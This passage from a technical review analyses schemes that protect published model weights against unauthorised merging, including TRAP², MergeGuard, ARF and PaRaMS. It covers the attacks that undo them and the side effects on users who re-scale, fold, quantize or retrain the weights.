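The car model suggests another explanation. Its accuracy on cars is at most 0.6% after averaging with one other model, but 76.63% after the larger average in the main results. The unprotected scores in those results closely match published eight-way merges, so the larger average presumably contains eight models and applies the car update at s = 0.125 instead of 0.5. The protected car model therefore works at s = 1, fails at 0.5 and does about as well as the base model at 0.125. That pattern would fit a ridge of high loss between the base model and the protected one, like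 the one TRAP² creates on purpose. Measuring the loss along the line between them would be a simple way to test this, but Chen and colleagues don't report doing so.

### Making the attention update larger

Guo and colleagues designed Anchor-Repulsive Fine-tuning (ARF) to counter their own Anchor-Guided Attack, which relies on updates being tiny compared with the base weights. During fine-tuning, ARF pushes the query, key, value and output matrices away from their base values until each update is about 5% as large as its base matrix, which is 5 to 50 times the usual size.

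The publisher then rearranges the attention matrices as MergeLock does. ARF doesn't push the MLP weights away from the base, because the attack matches neurons by angle and extra distance wouldn't hinder it. Like MergeLock, ARF can't protect an adapter.

The penalty that Guo and colleagues print is

λ·Σ min(0, ρ·‖W₀‖ − ‖W − W₀‖)

where the sum runs over the attention matrices, λ = 1 and ρ = 0.05. This can't be what they intended. Take a base matrix of size 100, so that the boundary is at 5. For an ordinary update of size 1, the bracket is 4, the minimum of 0 and 4 is 0, and nothing pushes the update outwards. For an update of size 8, the penalty is −3, and training can lower it without limit by moving further away.

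With max in place of min, the penalty is 4 for the small update and 0 for the large one, which matches their description of a push that stops at a boundary. The supplementary material doesn't repeat the formula, but the results also suggest that max is correct. With the printed version, an ordinary update would never reach the boundary, so ARF would be plain fine-tuning followed by a rearrangement. The attack should then work as well against ARF as it does against MergeLock, where it restores merged accuracy on ViT-B/32 to 66.39%. Against ARF, it reaches only 27.42%.

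### Both methods under the Anchor-Guided Attack

Guo and colleagues tested ARF and MergeGuard in the same merges as the rearrangement methods. The table gives average accuracy on the protected task after merging with task arithmetic.

| Model | Protection | Alone | Merged | Merged after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | None | 88.81 | 67.23 | – |
| | MergeGuard | 86.31 | 33.97 | 50.56 |
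| | ARF | 88.11 | 4.63 | 27.42 |
| ViT-L/14 | None | 94.31 | 84.58 | – |
| | MergeGuard | 90.19 | 43.41 | 63.60 |
| | ARF | 93.69 | 4.53 | 29.26 |
| GPT-2 | None | 81.94 | 68.79 | – |
| | MergeGuard | 77.70 | 58.20 | – |
| | ARF | 80.95 | 52.27 | 54.91 |

The scores before the attack are weak evidence about ARF's new element, the larger update, because ARF also includes a rearrangement and MergeGuard doesn't. MergeLock's rearrangement alone already lowers merged accuracy on ViT-B/32 to 5.10%. The scores after the attack are a better test, and ARF clearly outperforms MergeLock and MergeGuard on them. The order was the same with two newer merging methods on ViT-B/32. After the attack, merges with an ARF model scored 28.17% with CAT Merging and 34.28% with LOT Merging, while merges with a MergeGuard model scored 37.18% and 44.16% before any attack.

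ARF also costs less standalone accuracy. Its largest loss on any ViT-B/32 task is 1.7 points, on everyday scenes, where MergeGuard loses 10.7.

The attack has only limited success against MergeGuard. The merged ViT-B/32 averages 50.56% after the attack, compared with 48.3% for the base model, so it retains only about 6% of the gain from fine-tuning. Results varied widely by task. Accuracy on aerial scenes, land use and textures returned to within a point of the unprotected merge, but accuracy on cars reached only 34.26%, far below the base model.

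The attack's partial success is odd, since MergeGuard doesn't rearrange the weights. Shrinkage from the L2 penalty could be the reason. If the penalty has multiplied all of a head's query weights by 0.8, the attack's least-squares step will reverse the change, because it is invertible. The attack doesn't rescale MLP neurons, which would explain why recovery is incomplete. Guo and colleagues don't examine this explanation.

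A larger update doesn't automatically defeat the attack, so ARF's resistance also needs an explanation. The attack loses only the part of the update that lies in the column space of the protected matrix. If the update's directions were random, that part would be about 29% of the update's length in one head of ViT-B/32. For an update 5% the size of the base matrix, the lost part would be 1.4% of the matrix's size, which is more than an entire ordinary update. The recovered model could therefore be missing changes that the rest of its weights depend on.

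But the attack does only slightly worse as ρ rises, whereas this account implies that it should do much worse. When Guo and colleagues raised ρ from 0.02 to 0.08, merged accuracy after the attack fell from 28.75% to 26.36%, and standalone accuracy from 88.32% to 87.94%.

Another possibility is that the large update itself spoils the merge. After the attack, merges with an ARF model score about 21 points below the base version of ViT-B/32, so something in the recovered weights must be harming the merge. If an oversized attention update is enough to cause this, ARF would disrupt merging even without a rearrangement. Merging an ARF model before its rearrangement would test this, but Guo and colleagues report results only for the complete method.

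### Two very different results for PaRaMS

Chen and colleagues conclude that MergeGuard disrupts merging more than PaRaMS, the earlier method that reorders neurons and scales attention heads. On average, merging lowers accuracy from its standalone level by 52.11 points with MergeGuard and 30.76 with PaRaMS, but an unprotected merge already lowers it by 9.7 points. Compared with the unprotected merge, the drops are about 44 and 21 points.

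The larger problem is that nobody else has found PaRaMS to be so weak. The table compares average accuracy after task-arithmetic merges. Wang and colleagues average over both tasks in each pair, and the ranges cover their eight protected models.

| Source | Model and merge | Unprotected | PaRaMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | ViT-L/14, eight tasks | 84.5 | 63.4 |
| Guo and colleagues | ViT-L/14, eight tasks | 84.58 | 6.05 |
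| Wei and colleagues | ViT-L/14, two to seven models | about 90 to 77 | about 6 to 7 |
| Wang and colleagues | ViT-B/32, pairs | 77.7 to 90.8 | 5.4 to 15.4 |

The first two rows use the same model, eight datasets and merging method, but Chen and colleagues report 96.02% on handwritten digits after merging with PaRaMS, while Guo and colleagues report 9.82%.

The difference probably comes from how each group applied PaRaMS rather than from the merging procedure. Without protection, the two groups' scores agree to within about a point on every task. Their merged scores for MergeGuard also agree to within a point on six of the eight tasks. The exceptions are handwritten digits (11.35% and 17.08%) and textures (46.65% and 64.70%).

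One possible difference is the range of the random scaling factors, for which Wei and colleagues, who designed PaRaMS, give no numbers. Factors close to 1 would hardly change the attention weights. But the range can't be the whole explanation, because PaRaMS also reorders the MLP neurons. When Wei and colleagues applied only the reordering to a ViT-L/14 car model and merged it with models for six other tasks, average accuracy was 5.90%. It was 10.92% with only the scaling and 4.99% with both. A merge could keep 63% only if both parts had little effect.

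A small mistake could have disabled the reordering. PaRaMS takes an algorithm that normally finds the order of neurons that brings two models closest together, and reverses its goal. Without that reversal, the algorithm would leave a fine-tuned model's neurons almost where they were, because they already match the base model's. This is only a guess, but the reported numbers contain at least one inconsistency. Chen and colleagues' introduction gives 96.02% as the merged accuracy on handwritten digits without MergeGuard, but their results list that figure for PaRaMS and 98.94% for the unprotected merge.

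Three of the four groups found that merges with a PaRaMS model are close to useless, so the comparison by Chen and colleagues probably understates PaRaMS. If someone merges the weights as published, rearranging them as PaRaMS does causes more damage than MergeGuard. MergeGuard causes more damage if that person first runs the Anchor-Guided Attack, which on ViT-L/14 restores merges with PaRaMS to 82.72% but merges with MergeGuard to only 63.60%.

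## Ways around protection built in by training

TRAP² involves no rearrangement for the Anchor-Guided Attack to undo. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack designed for TRAP², so the only evidence on stronger attempts to get past it comes from the paper that introduced it.

Someone who wants a protected skill in a larger system has several options, which differ mainly in what they require.

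| Approach | What it requires | Tested on protected weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the models separate and choose one per request | Storage and a way to choose | No |
| Run all the models and average their final answers | One run per model for each request | No |
| Merge with only the protected update at full strength | The published weights | No |
| Subtract the protected update after merging | The published weights | Yes, MergeGuard |
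| Fit the merge to sample inputs | 64 to 100 examples per task | Yes, TRAP² |
| Fine-tune the merged model | Labelled examples | Yes, TRAP² |
| Retrain the protected update so that it tolerates re-scaling | Examples and a training run | No |
| Train a copy on the protected model's answers | Inputs and a training run | Yes, PaRaMS |

### Using the protected model without merging it

The simplest option is to store several adapters next to one copy of the base model and load one for each request instead of merging them. The chosen adapter then runs at s = 1 with nothing added. The publisher has to support this standalone use, so no protection built in by training can prevent it.

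On the eight image tasks, choosing the right adapter is trivial. CLIP needs a list of candidate labels, so anyone who supplies a list of car types already knows that the task is to classify cars. With the right ViT-B/32 adapter used for each task, a collection that includes one TRAP² adapter would average about 88%, well above any eight-way merge of these adapters, protected or not.

Requests to a language model don't come with a task label, so the system needs a router, a program that picks the adapter. *Towards Continual Motion-Language Agents* (2026) compares routing with merging for a model that describes human movements in words. Captions scored 30.77 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with reference captions, when the router picked one adapter, and 17.46 when its top two adapters were merged in proportion to its scores. Routing also did better on the other four measures, though this was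 a single run.

Tang and colleagues report a similar gap for five language adapters. A router that always chose correctly kept 99.1% of the adapters' gains, while direct averaging kept 70.5%. The safety adapter lost the most from averaging, keeping 58.3%. But these numbers are weak evidence about the size of the gap, because they come from a simulator and pilot runs, and a router that always chooses correctly should keep 100% by definition.

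A good router takes some work to build. According to *LoRAWeaver* (2026), most trained routers handle only a fixed set of adapters, so adding one means retraining or updating the router. Some routers avoid training by choosing the adapter that responds most strongly to the input. TRAP² could confuse such a router if it makes an adapter's weights unusually large or small, but nobody has reported testing this. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* also warns that a poor router can fail badly on unfamiliar inputs.

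Many systems described as routers also blend the adapters they select, and this matters for TRAP². *LoRA on the Go* (2025) describes one that picks several adapters for each request and adds up their outputs inside each layer, using normalised weights. For two adapters with weights w₁ and w₂, the layer computes

W₀·x + w₁·ΔW₁·x + w₂·ΔW₂·x = (W₀ + w₁·ΔW₁ + w₂·ΔW₂)·x

The right-hand side is a merged layer with scales w₁ and w₂. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, a protected adapter runs at one of those scales, where TRAP² has trained it to fail. The method in *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) performs nearly as well as an oracle that always uses the right adapter, but it also blends adapters by weight. It would have to select a single adapter to get around TRAP².

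Averaging the models' final answers instead keeps every update at s = 1, because each complete model runs separately and only the probabilities they assign to each answer are combined. *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (2026) finds that averaging probabilities works better than averaging the raw scores behind them. One reason may be that a probability can't exceed 1. With eight equally weighted models, one that is badly wrong can lower the right answer's average probability by at most 12.5 percentage points, while a raw score has no such limit. However, running eight models takes about eight times as much computation as running one.

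Neither approach fully replaces a merge. A router gives each request one adapter, so a question that needs medical knowledge and mathematics gets only one of the two skills. The protected file also stays intact, which helps the publisher because any watermark in it should survive and someone who inspects the system can recognise the file.

### Arithmetic on the published weights

Someone who still wants a single model could keep the protected update at s = 1 and scale down only its partners. Ordinary updates still work fairly well when scaled down, so the partners might keep some of their skills at a scale of 0.3. Jang and colleagues didn't test this. Their data-free merges either used one coefficient for every update or weakened the protected update as the partner grew stronger. The uneven merge would work only if the protected model still works after a modest sideways shift in its weights,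 and TRAP² doesn't directly train the model to fail under such a shift. The method also can't combine two protected updates, because neither could be scaled down.

Chen and colleagues tested MergeGuard on ViT-L/14 against two attacks of their own. Unmask merges the models as usual, then subtracts 0.3 times the protected model's weights. GradErase retrains the merged model on a limited amount of data. The table gives accuracy on the protected task.

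| Protected task | Base model | Unmask | GradErase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 68.24 | 67.75 | 67.36 |
| Cars | 77.94 | 71.19 | 71.58 |
| Aerial scenes | 71.33 | 68.35 | 76.60 |
| Land use | 62.72 | 64.44 | 64.10 |
| House numbers | 58.45 | 68.71 | 54.08 |
| Traffic signs | 50.55 | 51.50 | 14.58 |
| Handwritten digits | 76.36 | 71.79 | 10.28 |
| Textures | 55.37 | 53.46 | 55.60 |
| Average | 65.12 | 64.64 | 51.77 |

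Unmask raises the protected merge's average well above the 40.26% it scores without an attack, but no higher than the base model's 65.12%, so the person merging gains nothing from the publisher's training.

The arithmetic suggests why. Suppose the merge applied every update at 0.3:

W₀ + 0.3·ΔW_P + 0.3·(the partners' updates)

Subtracting 0.3·ΔW_P leaves the base model plus the partners, which is the merge the attacker would have made without the protected model. Unmask can therefore repair collateral damage to the partners, but so can leaving the protected model out. The printed formula subtracts 0.3 times the full weights, including the base model's, but accuracy so close to the base model's suggests that the experiment subtracted only the update.

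House numbers are the one clear exception, at about ten points above the base model. The partner trained on handwritten digits could be responsible, although there was no matching gain for handwritten digits, which ended up below the base model.

GradErase tries to avoid the direction in which MergeGuard disturbed the weights. The attacker estimates that direction, v, and removes it from each gradient g during retraining:

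g′ = g − (g·v / ‖v‖²)·v

For example, if g = (3, 4) and v = (0, 2), the remaining gradient is (3, 0). Chen and colleagues blame the poor results on a noisy estimate of v. But even with a perfect estimate, the projection would block movement in both directions along v. If MergeGuard has pushed the weights along v, undoing that change requires moving them back along v, which GradErase prevents. Ordinary retraining on the same data might do better, but Chen and colleagues don't report that comparison.

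GradErase recovers about a fifth of the fine-tuning gain on aerial scenes, but on traffic signs and handwritten digits it leaves accuracy almost as low as before the attack.

In Chen and colleagues' results, the gap between MergeGuard and the unprotected merge after Unmask is only about 6 points on everyday scenes and 11 on cars, and it exceeds 20 points on just three tasks. This contradicts their conclusion that MergeGuard keeps a margin of at least 20% on all tasks under attack. The comparison with the base model is a better argument for MergeGuard, but it has to be made task by task, because Guo and colleagues' Anchor-Guided Attack has a similar average on ViT-L/14 (63.60%) yet restores land-use accuracy to 90.47%.

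### Merging with a few examples

Someone with sample data can use it to fit the merge, instead of only choosing how strongly to apply the updates. Jang and colleagues tested three methods that do this, and fine-tuning after the merge, on eight ViT-B/32 adapters, one of which was protected by TRAP².

RegMean works on one layer at a time. It runs each task's examples through that task's own model and records the inputs to the layer, X_i. It then looks for a single matrix W that gives nearly the same outputs as each original matrix W_i:

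minimise Σ ‖W·X_i − W_i·X_i‖²

This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution. If a layer had only one input, the solution would be an average of the tasks' updates, weighted by the sum of each task's squared inputs. If those sums were 3 and 1 for two tasks, their updates would be scaled by 0.75 and 0.25. TRAP² should make a protected update fail at either scale.

With many inputs, RegMean can do better, because if one task's inputs lie in directions that no other task uses, W can apply that task's update there at full strength. In theory, an attacker could get around TRAP² completely this way. But a typical attention input in ViT-B/32 has 768 numbers, and 100 images supply about 5,000 such inputs per task, so the tasks have to share directions and W can't apply every task's update at full strength.

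The test used 100 images per task. RegMean scored 49.11% when it merged eight ordinary adapters and 9.48% when one of them was protected. Guessing would give about 5%. Task arithmetic scored higher on the protected merge, at 23.12%. RegMean isn't a strong attack, though, because it beat task arithmetic by less than a point even when nothing was protected.

RegMean records each layer's inputs from the original models, but merging the earlier layers changes the inputs to later ones. Chain of Merges (CoM) corrects this by recomputing the inputs after merging each layer. Jang and colleagues found that CoM often gave a protected adapter as much weight as its ordinary version, or more. CoM therefore doesn't deal with a harmful adapter by reducing its weight.

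ProDistill uses the original models as teachers. It learns a separate coefficient for every weight in every update, so that the merged model's internal features match each teacher's on 64 images per task. The protected model works normally as a teacher because it runs alone.

The last method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the merged model on 64 labelled images per task. The table shows average accuracy over all eight tasks for each choice of protected adapter. The base model averages 42.48%.

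| Protected adapter | CoM | ProDistill | Fine-tuning after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 43.59 | 52.05 | 34.49 |
| Textures | 38.42 | 70.73 | 48.40 |
| Land use | 42.62 | 33.85 | 51.38 |
| Traffic signs | 7.98 | 20.39 | 41.05 |
| Handwritten digits | 20.87 | 50.28 | 50.24 |
| Aerial scenes | 36.43 | 42.68 | 36.45 |
| Aircraft | 49.38 | 64.17 | 49.33 |
| House numbers | 19.37 | 59.08 | 52.63 |
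| Average of the eight | 32.33 | 49.15 | 45.50 |
| No protected adapter | 64.78 | 73.82 | 56.86 |

Protection greatly lowers the merged model's score with every method. With ProDistill, an ordinary merge scores 31 points above the base model, and a protected merge scores less than 7 points above it. Still, two of the three averages for protected merges are above the base model's, which never happened in the data-free merges.

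Results vary widely depending on which task's adapter is protected. ProDistill reaches an average of 70.73% when the texture adapter is protected but only 20.39% when the traffic-sign adapter is. TRAP² may still have worked in the texture case, despite the high average. The average fell by 3.1 points, or 24.7 points in total across eight tasks. That is almost exactly the 24.6-point gap between an ordinary texture adapter on its own (68.7%) and the base model (44.1%), so the merged model could have lost the entire texture skill and kept everything else. It could also have lost about three points on every task and kept most of the texture skill. Jang and colleagues report only the averages, so there is no way to tell which happened.

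The traffic-sign result is easier to interpret. The average fell by 53 points, and one task can account for at most 12.5 of them, so the seven partner tasks must have lost more than 46 points each on average.

Leaving out the protected adapter might have worked better than any of these recoveries. If the other seven tasks kept their accuracy and the protected task fell to the base model's level, the ProDistill average would stay above 65% whichever adapter was left out. Only the texture merge scores that high, and the same estimate suggests that leaving out the texture adapter would do about as well. Someone who only wants a good general model could test the merge with and without each adapter and drop the one that harms it. They would lose the protected skill, as the publisher wants, but the damage to the other tasks would disappear.

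TRAP² doesn't limit which merged models ProDistill can reach. Suppose a base weight is 1.0 and one partner's update to it is +0.2. A coefficient of 2.5 on that update gives a merged weight of 1.5, and other coefficients can give any other value. As long as at least one update to each weight is non-zero, ProDistill could in principle reach the exact weights of the ordinary merge that scored 73.82%. It must fall short because it has too little data or because the search is difficult. More images might therefore help a lot, but Jang and colleagues tried only one sample size.

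The same question applies to fine-tuning. Sixty-four images cover less than a third of the 196 car types. If fine-tuning started from the task-arithmetic merges, the 512 labelled images raised the protected merge by about 22 points and the ordinary one by about 9, cutting the gap between them from 25 points to 11. A larger set might narrow it further. The results also don't include the base model fine-tuned on the same images, which would show whether the protected merge contributed anything to the 45.50% result.

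### Retraining the update before merging

An attacker could also try to remove the fragility before merging. TRAP² subtracts the loss at random scales from its objective, so the obvious countermeasure is to add it instead:

L(1) + λ·E[w(s)·L(s)]

An attacker could train the protected weights further to try to keep the model accurate at every strength s. This would require inputs from the protected task but no labels, because the protected model's outputs at s = 1 can serve as the answers. Nobody appears to have tested this.

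The earlier model with two weights suggests that retraining could work, though perhaps only partly. The protected update leads to u = −20 and v = −0.2. Retraining could move the weights to u = v = −2, which keeps the score at 4 when s = 1 and lowers the loss at half strength from 3.82 to 0.58. The score would then be (1 − 3s)², which is never negative but is zero at s = 1/3, where the model can only guess. The ordinary update has a loss of 0.10 at half strength, so the repaired one would still merge less well. It is an open question whether a large network would get stuck in the same way.

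An attacker could also retrain the update with MergOPT, an optimiser from Yang and colleagues that simulates merging. Ordinary training settings matter too. *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?* (Zhang et al., 2026) finds that learning rate, weight decay, batch size and data augmentation all affect the noise in training, and that this noise helps predict whether separately trained models will merge. Anyone who retrains a protected update can choose all of these settings.

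### Copying the protected model

There is a general argument that no protection of this kind can be absolute. It has four premises:

1. The protected model is useful alone, so most of its answers are good.
2. Anyone with the weights can run it on as many inputs as they like.
3. Those inputs and answers can train a fresh update to the base model, with no protection in it.
4. The fresh update merges like any other ordinary update.

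If all four hold, the publisher can raise the price of merging to the price of making a copy, but no higher.

The first premise is the same as the requirement that the weights work on their own, which the TRAP² adapters meet. The second holds for any public release, since the publisher can't limit how often people run a model on their own computers. They still need suitable inputs, and scans of a rare disease may be harder to find than photographs of cars.

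The third and fourth premises need experiments. The most direct evidence comes from Wei, Yu and Sakuma, who distilled a model protected with PaRaMS and found that the copy merged almost as well as an unprotected model. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with TRAP² or MergeGuard. There is good reason to expect a similar result, because a copy trained only on the protected model's answers at s = 1 gets no signal that would make it fail at other scales. This is ordinary fine-tuning with another model's labels. The result could differ if the attacker also copied the protected model's weights or internal features.

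*An Empirical Study on the Resilience of Partial Merging to Model Clone Attacks* (Wu, Hao and Lim, ICML 2026 poster) shows how much seeing a model's weights helps an attacker copy it. In the study, several parties merge only the lower layers of their models and keep the upper layers private. An attacker queries a victim's model about 100 times and trains a replacement for the private layers. For a ViT-B/32 texture model, the clone reached 85.15% accuracy when the attacker knew the victim's lower layers and the structure of the upper ones, even without any of the victim's data. Accuracy was 2.39%, about chance, when the attacker knew neither.

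An attacker has an even better position with a public release, because every layer is visible. But the experiment supports the copying argument only in part. The clone keeps the victim's lower layers, so it isn't a fresh update, and Wu and colleagues don't merge it afterwards. Some of the scores also look too high. One ViT-L/14 clone reached 97.87% on textures, while Chen and colleagues' fully fine-tuned ViT-L/14 scored only 84.15%. The attack doesn't always work so well, since an attacker with the same knowledge got only 52.54% from a ViT-L/14 clone of a land-use model.

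A publisher might respond by making the model hard to copy. It could alter the model's answers slightly as it generates them, so that they make poor training data. This could work for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but someone who has the weights can generate answers without the alteration. The publisher could also train the model to give meaningless answers to inputs unrelated to its task. That would hinder someone who has only unrelated images, but not someone who has images from the task itself.

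Copying is hard to prevent because a classifier has to give its users correct labels, which are also good training data for a copy. It is slightly easier to hinder with language models, since a copy probably learns less from a model that gives only the final number for a mathematics problem than from one that writes out its steps. But many users want the steps, so withholding them would make the release less useful. Neither TRAP² nor MergeGuard includes any defence against copying.

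Chen and colleagues exclude distillation from the threats that MergeGuard has to withstand, assuming that a free rider won't pay for retraining even if the dataset for the protected task is available to download. This assumption is reasonable for a large language model and someone without the hardware to train it, but much weaker for small models. In timing tests by Jang and colleagues, ordinary ViT-B/32 adapters took between 21 and 65 minutes to reach the target accuracy on a single graphics card. If the dataset is available, a free rider can train on it directly, without the protected model. In the PaRaMS test, direct training was also faster than distillation.

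Protection helps a publisher most when the training data are private, the kind of inputs the model handles are hard to find, or the model is expensive to train. It does very little for a small adapter trained on a public dataset, because a determined free rider can replace the adapter in about an hour.

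## What ordinary users of protected weights lose

Tests of protected weights measure standalone accuracy on one task, at a strength of exactly s = 1. Many people who download weights turn an adapter's strength up or down, fold it into the base weights, compress the model to fit a smaller machine, train it further or move the update to a newer base model. Each of these changes alters the weights, and TRAP² trains an update to work at one strength only. Jang and colleagues report results for re-scaling a protected update that is used alone, but they report no tests of the other changes.

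### Changing an adapter's strength

Image-generation software often has a slider for an adapter's strength, so that users can soften a heavy style. Setting it to 0.5 halves the adapter's update, as averaging two models does. A protection that makes a model fail when averaged therefore also makes it fail at this setting, and all eight protected image adapters failed at half strength.

Small adjustments are probably safe, because TRAP²'s penalty doesn't apply when s is between 0.95 and 1.05, and the loss shouldn't jump at either end of that range. For example, if the loss curve is level at s = 1 and has a second derivative of 4, the loss rises by 0.005 at s = 0.95 and by 0.08 at s = 0.8. Real curves may be steeper, and Jang and colleagues don't state a safe range.

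A user can also change the scale by accident. LoRA software usually multiplies an adapter by alpha, a value in the settings file, divided by the adapter's rank. Jang and colleagues set both to 16 for their image adapters, so the scale is 1. Someone who rebuilds the settings file and enters an alpha of 8 runs the adapter at half strength.

Some users have good reasons to weaken an update. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that mixing an instruction-tuned model with its base consistently produces models more accurate than either. The mixtures are also better calibrated than the tuned model, meaning their confidence more closely matches how often they are right. Such a mixture applies the tuned model's update at a scale below 1, so TRAP² would rule it out.

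Ordinary adapters tolerate re-scaling much better. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (Xu, Min and colleagues, 2026) analyses a linear classifier whose base weights give every class a score of zero on the new task's inputs. The scores then come entirely from the adapter, so scaling it by 0.5 halves every score and doesn't change which class scores highest. Real networks are more complicated, but this helps to explain why users expect to be able to adjust an adapter's strength with a slider.

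### Folding an adapter into low-precision weights

Adding an adapter permanently to the base weights shouldn't change the model, but computers round the result. Many language models use bf16, a 16-bit format with about eight binary digits of precision. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.0039 apart. If a base weight is 0.5 and the adapter adds 0.001, the sum rounds back to 0.5 and the change disappears. If the adapter adds 0.003, the sum rounds up to 0.5039, and the change is 30% too large.

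Rounding can therefore alter an update's effective scale, its strength measured along its own direction. Suppose the base weights are already in bf16 and the update's entries follow a bell curve. The effective scale then depends on how large a typical entry (one standard deviation) is compared with the gap between neighbouring numbers:

| Typical entry, as a share of the gap | Effective scale after folding |
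|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.99 |
| 1/3 | 0.78 |
| 1/4 | 0.43 |

These sizes are realistic. Guo and colleagues found that base weights are typically 100 to 1,000 times as large as an update, and the gap in bf16 is between 1/256 and 1/128 of the weight. At a ratio of 100, a typical entry is larger than the gap and folding does little harm. At 1,000, the entry is between an eighth and a quarter of the gap, so most of the change to a typical weight is lost, though weights near zero have finer gaps and keep more of it. A model with an ordinary update folded in would then move back towards the base model. A TRAP² update could end up at a scale where it was trained to fail, even though nobody chose to re-scale it.

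Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, measured how folding affects ordinary adapters. Their adapters were trained to make Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B ignore hints such as "I believe the answer is B". They decided in advance to accept folding if at least 99% of 3,406 test answers stayed the same and each of three summary rates moved by no more than two percentage points. Only 3 of 51 adapters passed, and the share of unchanged answers ranged from 92.4% to 99.1%.

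Folding barely moved most of the summary rates, so it usually changed some answers without making the model noticeably worse. The main exception was a method whose updates were small and spread out. On Gemma, folding raised the rate at which models trained with this method followed unfamiliar kinds of misleading hint by 5.9 points, which suggests that rounding had removed part of the training. MergeGuard is designed to spread an update over many small changes, so it may have the same weakness if it works as intended.

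None of the 51 adapters was protected, so these results don't show how a TRAP² adapter would respond. Users can avoid the risk by keeping the adapter separate, as Gupta and colleagues did when they reran their experiments, or by folding it in at 32-bit precision.

### Quantizing and pruning

Quantization stores weights in fewer bits, often four, which allows only 16 different values within each small block of weights. In Jang and colleagues' QLoRA test, the base model was already in four bits during training, so the adapter could adjust to its rounding errors. A user who quantizes a finished model adds rounding errors that weren't present when the protected update was trained, as does a user who attaches an adapter trained on the full-precision base to a four-bit copy.

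These errors are large. If weights follow a bell curve, even the best set of 16 values leaves a typical error of about a tenth of the weights' size, which by Guo and colleagues' measurements is 10 to 100 times the length of an ordinary update. But the errors point in nearly random directions, so very little of the error lies along the update. In the attention matrices of ViT-B/32, random errors of this size would change the effective scale by less than 2%, which is well inside the gap that TRAP² leaves around s = 1.

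The danger therefore comes mostly from movement off the line that TRAP² trains on. It's unclear whether TRAP² also makes a model more sensitive to random movement of this kind. Models in flat regions of the loss landscape tend to quantize better. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, continued the pretraining of a one-billion-parameter model with SAM, an optimiser that looks for weights whose neighbours also have low loss. When quantized to four bits, this model lost 40% less benchmark performance than one trained with the usual optimiser.

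*Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) reports a smaller benefit from seeking flatness. Four-bit quantization raised a small language model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 11.1% after training with AdamW, and by about 10.4% after training with flatness-seeking versions of AdamW. Seeking flatness didn't help with plain stochastic gradient descent.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) found in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* that quantization error diverges from validation loss once the learning rate starts to fall, largely regardless of how much data the model has seen. A fair test of TRAP² would therefore quantize protected and ordinary updates trained on the same learning-rate schedule.

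Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, is riskier when users prune only the update to save space than when they prune the whole model. If an update's entries follow a bell curve, deleting the smaller half of them leaves 93% of its squared length, so its effective scale is 0.93, just outside TRAP²'s gap. Deleting a random half lowers the scale to about 0.5 unless the user doubles the remaining entries. Pruning the whole model is more like quantization, since most of the disturbance is largely unrelated to the update.

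### Further training and newer base models

Someone who downloads a model for medical questions may want to train it further on their own hospital's records. The new training moves the weights, and the model may forget part of what it knew. Watts and colleagues estimate the increase in loss on the old task as

½·‖Δ‖²·κ

where ‖Δ‖ is the distance that the new training moves the weights and κ is the curvature of the old loss in that direction. A protected update has high curvature along its own direction, so the estimate suggests extra forgetting if the new training moves the model partly back towards the base.

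Experiments mostly support the link between curvature and forgetting. After further training, a model trained for flatness forgot 31% less than an ordinary one on one mathematics dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on a set of general instructions, but no less on a music dataset. These experiments flattened the loss of a base model and then trained all of its weights, so protected adapters might behave differently.

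Weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every training step, could move a protected adapter in the wrong direction. Xu and colleagues note that the AdamW optimiser applies it to both of an adapter's matrices in standard LoRA training. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.1, decay multiplies each matrix by about 0.90 over 10,000 steps, so their product shrinks to 0.82 of its original strength. The more common setting of 0.01 leaves it at 0.98. Training on data that use the protected skill will counteract this shrinkage, but training on an unrelated task may not.

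Moving an update to a revised base model raises a different problem. If the new base is W₀ + D, applying the old update gives

W₀ + D + ΔW

which is a merge with D at full strength. The protected update stays at s = 1, but D pushes the model sideways and may also add to the update or cancel part of it. If D contains 20% of the same movement, for example, the effective scale becomes 1.2. Ordinary updates can be useful after a move like this. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* describes Shadow-FT, a method that trains on a base model and then merges the result into the instruction-tuned version. Jang and colleagues assume that the base model never changes and leave revised bases outside the scope of their work.

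### Training for the opposite result

Other researchers want updates that work at many strengths. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SMAT*, use nearly the same idea as TRAP² with the opposite sign. Their method trains on the published weights for three steps out of four. On the fourth, it simulates a merge by multiplying the update by a random scale between 0.2 and 1 (or 0.1 and 1 for image models), deleting a random half of its entries in the main weight matrices and doubling the rest, and adding random noise to stand in for other people's updates. This approximates the objective

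¾·L(1) + ¼·E[L(simulated merge)]

The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with SMAT. The merged scores are averages over five merging methods, with eight tasks for the image models and seven for the language models.

| Model | Ordinary, alone | SMAT, alone | Ordinary, merged | SMAT, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 89.26 | 89.27 | 70.87 | 74.46 |
| ViT-L/14 | 93.97 | 93.66 | 84.00 | 87.78 |
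| Llama-3.2-1B | 54.43 | 56.61 | 42.02 | 45.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.88 | 61.23 | 55.97 | 58.49 |

SMAT also widened the region of low loss, both when Gu and colleagues re-scaled an update and when they added updates for other tasks. It slowed training by less than 2%, far less than TRAP² did. In *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026), a simpler approach had a much smaller effect. Penalizing large gradients during fine-tuning raised merged accuracy by an average of only 0.41.

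When Gu and colleagues removed SMAT's parts one at a time in tests on the smaller Llama model, merged scores fell by 2.10 points without the noise, 1.25 without the random scales and 1.07 without the deletions. Sideways movement may therefore matter more in merges than changes of scale, the only part TRAP² simulates. A publisher could strengthen TRAP² by also training the update to fail under random noise. But quantization adds errors much like random noise, so this would probably make the model worse for people who quantize it.

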